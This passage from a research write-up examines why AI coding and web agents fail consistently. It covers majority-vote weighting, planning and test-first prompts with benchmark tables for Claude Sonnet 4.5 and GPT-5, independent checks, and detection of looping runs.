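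Althoubi found that weighting votes by signals such as token probability, response length and the model's assessment of its own answer didn't help either. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote led to the same result 98.5% of the time, as we would expect when most samples already agree. Ou and colleagues did improve search agents by weighting votes by stated confidence, but a weight can only change the outcome if at least one sample gives a different answer.

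Mehta tried two prompts for coding agents, each of which added a step before the first edit. In one, the agent had to state its understanding of the bug and its plan. In the other, it had to write and run a small test that failed because of the bug.

| Model | Prompt | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | State understanding and plan | 64.8% |
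| GPT-5 | None | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | State understanding and plan | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | Write a failing test first | 44.0% |

With the test-first prompt, GPT-5's silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. But a task counts as a silent failure only if all five runs submit a patch, and with this prompt about six of the 250 runs submitted nothing. Those missing patches could explain the whole drop, even if GPT-5 solved no additional tasks.

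These prompts might fail because an agent that has misread a bug report will state the misreading clearly and plan around it. For example, if it mistakes the task for adding a warning, it will write a test that fails because there is no warning, and its patch will then pass that test.

### Checks against the environment

The project's own tests caught every silent failure in Mehta's study, but only because failure was defined as failing those tests. The agent couldn't see them, and outside a benchmark there is often no ready-made test for a new bug. Still, the result shows that it helps to have checks written by people who know what the fix is supposed to do, because those checks aren't based on the agent's misreading.

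A reliable test can also choose among several attempts. If the tests could pick the best of three patches, success would rise from 65% to 74% for Claude and from 44% to 58% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 failed 19 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, so even a perfect test choosing among those runs couldn't have raised its success rate above 62%.

Agents don't always use the evidence available to them. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the original bug report. Running the code as the report described would have shown that the problem was gone. Yet each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. GPT-5 did best, making no edits in 40% of its runs. The experiment covered only ten tasks, with five runs per model on each.

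Some consistent failures can be detected without a test. A rule that flagged any sequence of three commands repeated at least three times caught every task on which Gemini never submitted a patch, and it raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. Mehta also found that silent failures were more common in shorter runs (correlation −0.26). However, GPT-5 and Llama 4 had both the shortest runs and the most silent failures, so differences between the models could explain much of that correlation, and a rule that flagged short runs might mostly identify which model was running.

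Web agents can check some of their work in a similar way. After saving a form, an agent can reload the page and confirm that the new value is there. This would catch a failed save even if the agent had assumed in every sample that the save worked. But if the agent misread the instruction and changed the billing address instead of the shipping address, the reloaded page would show the new billing address, as the agent expected, and the check would pass.
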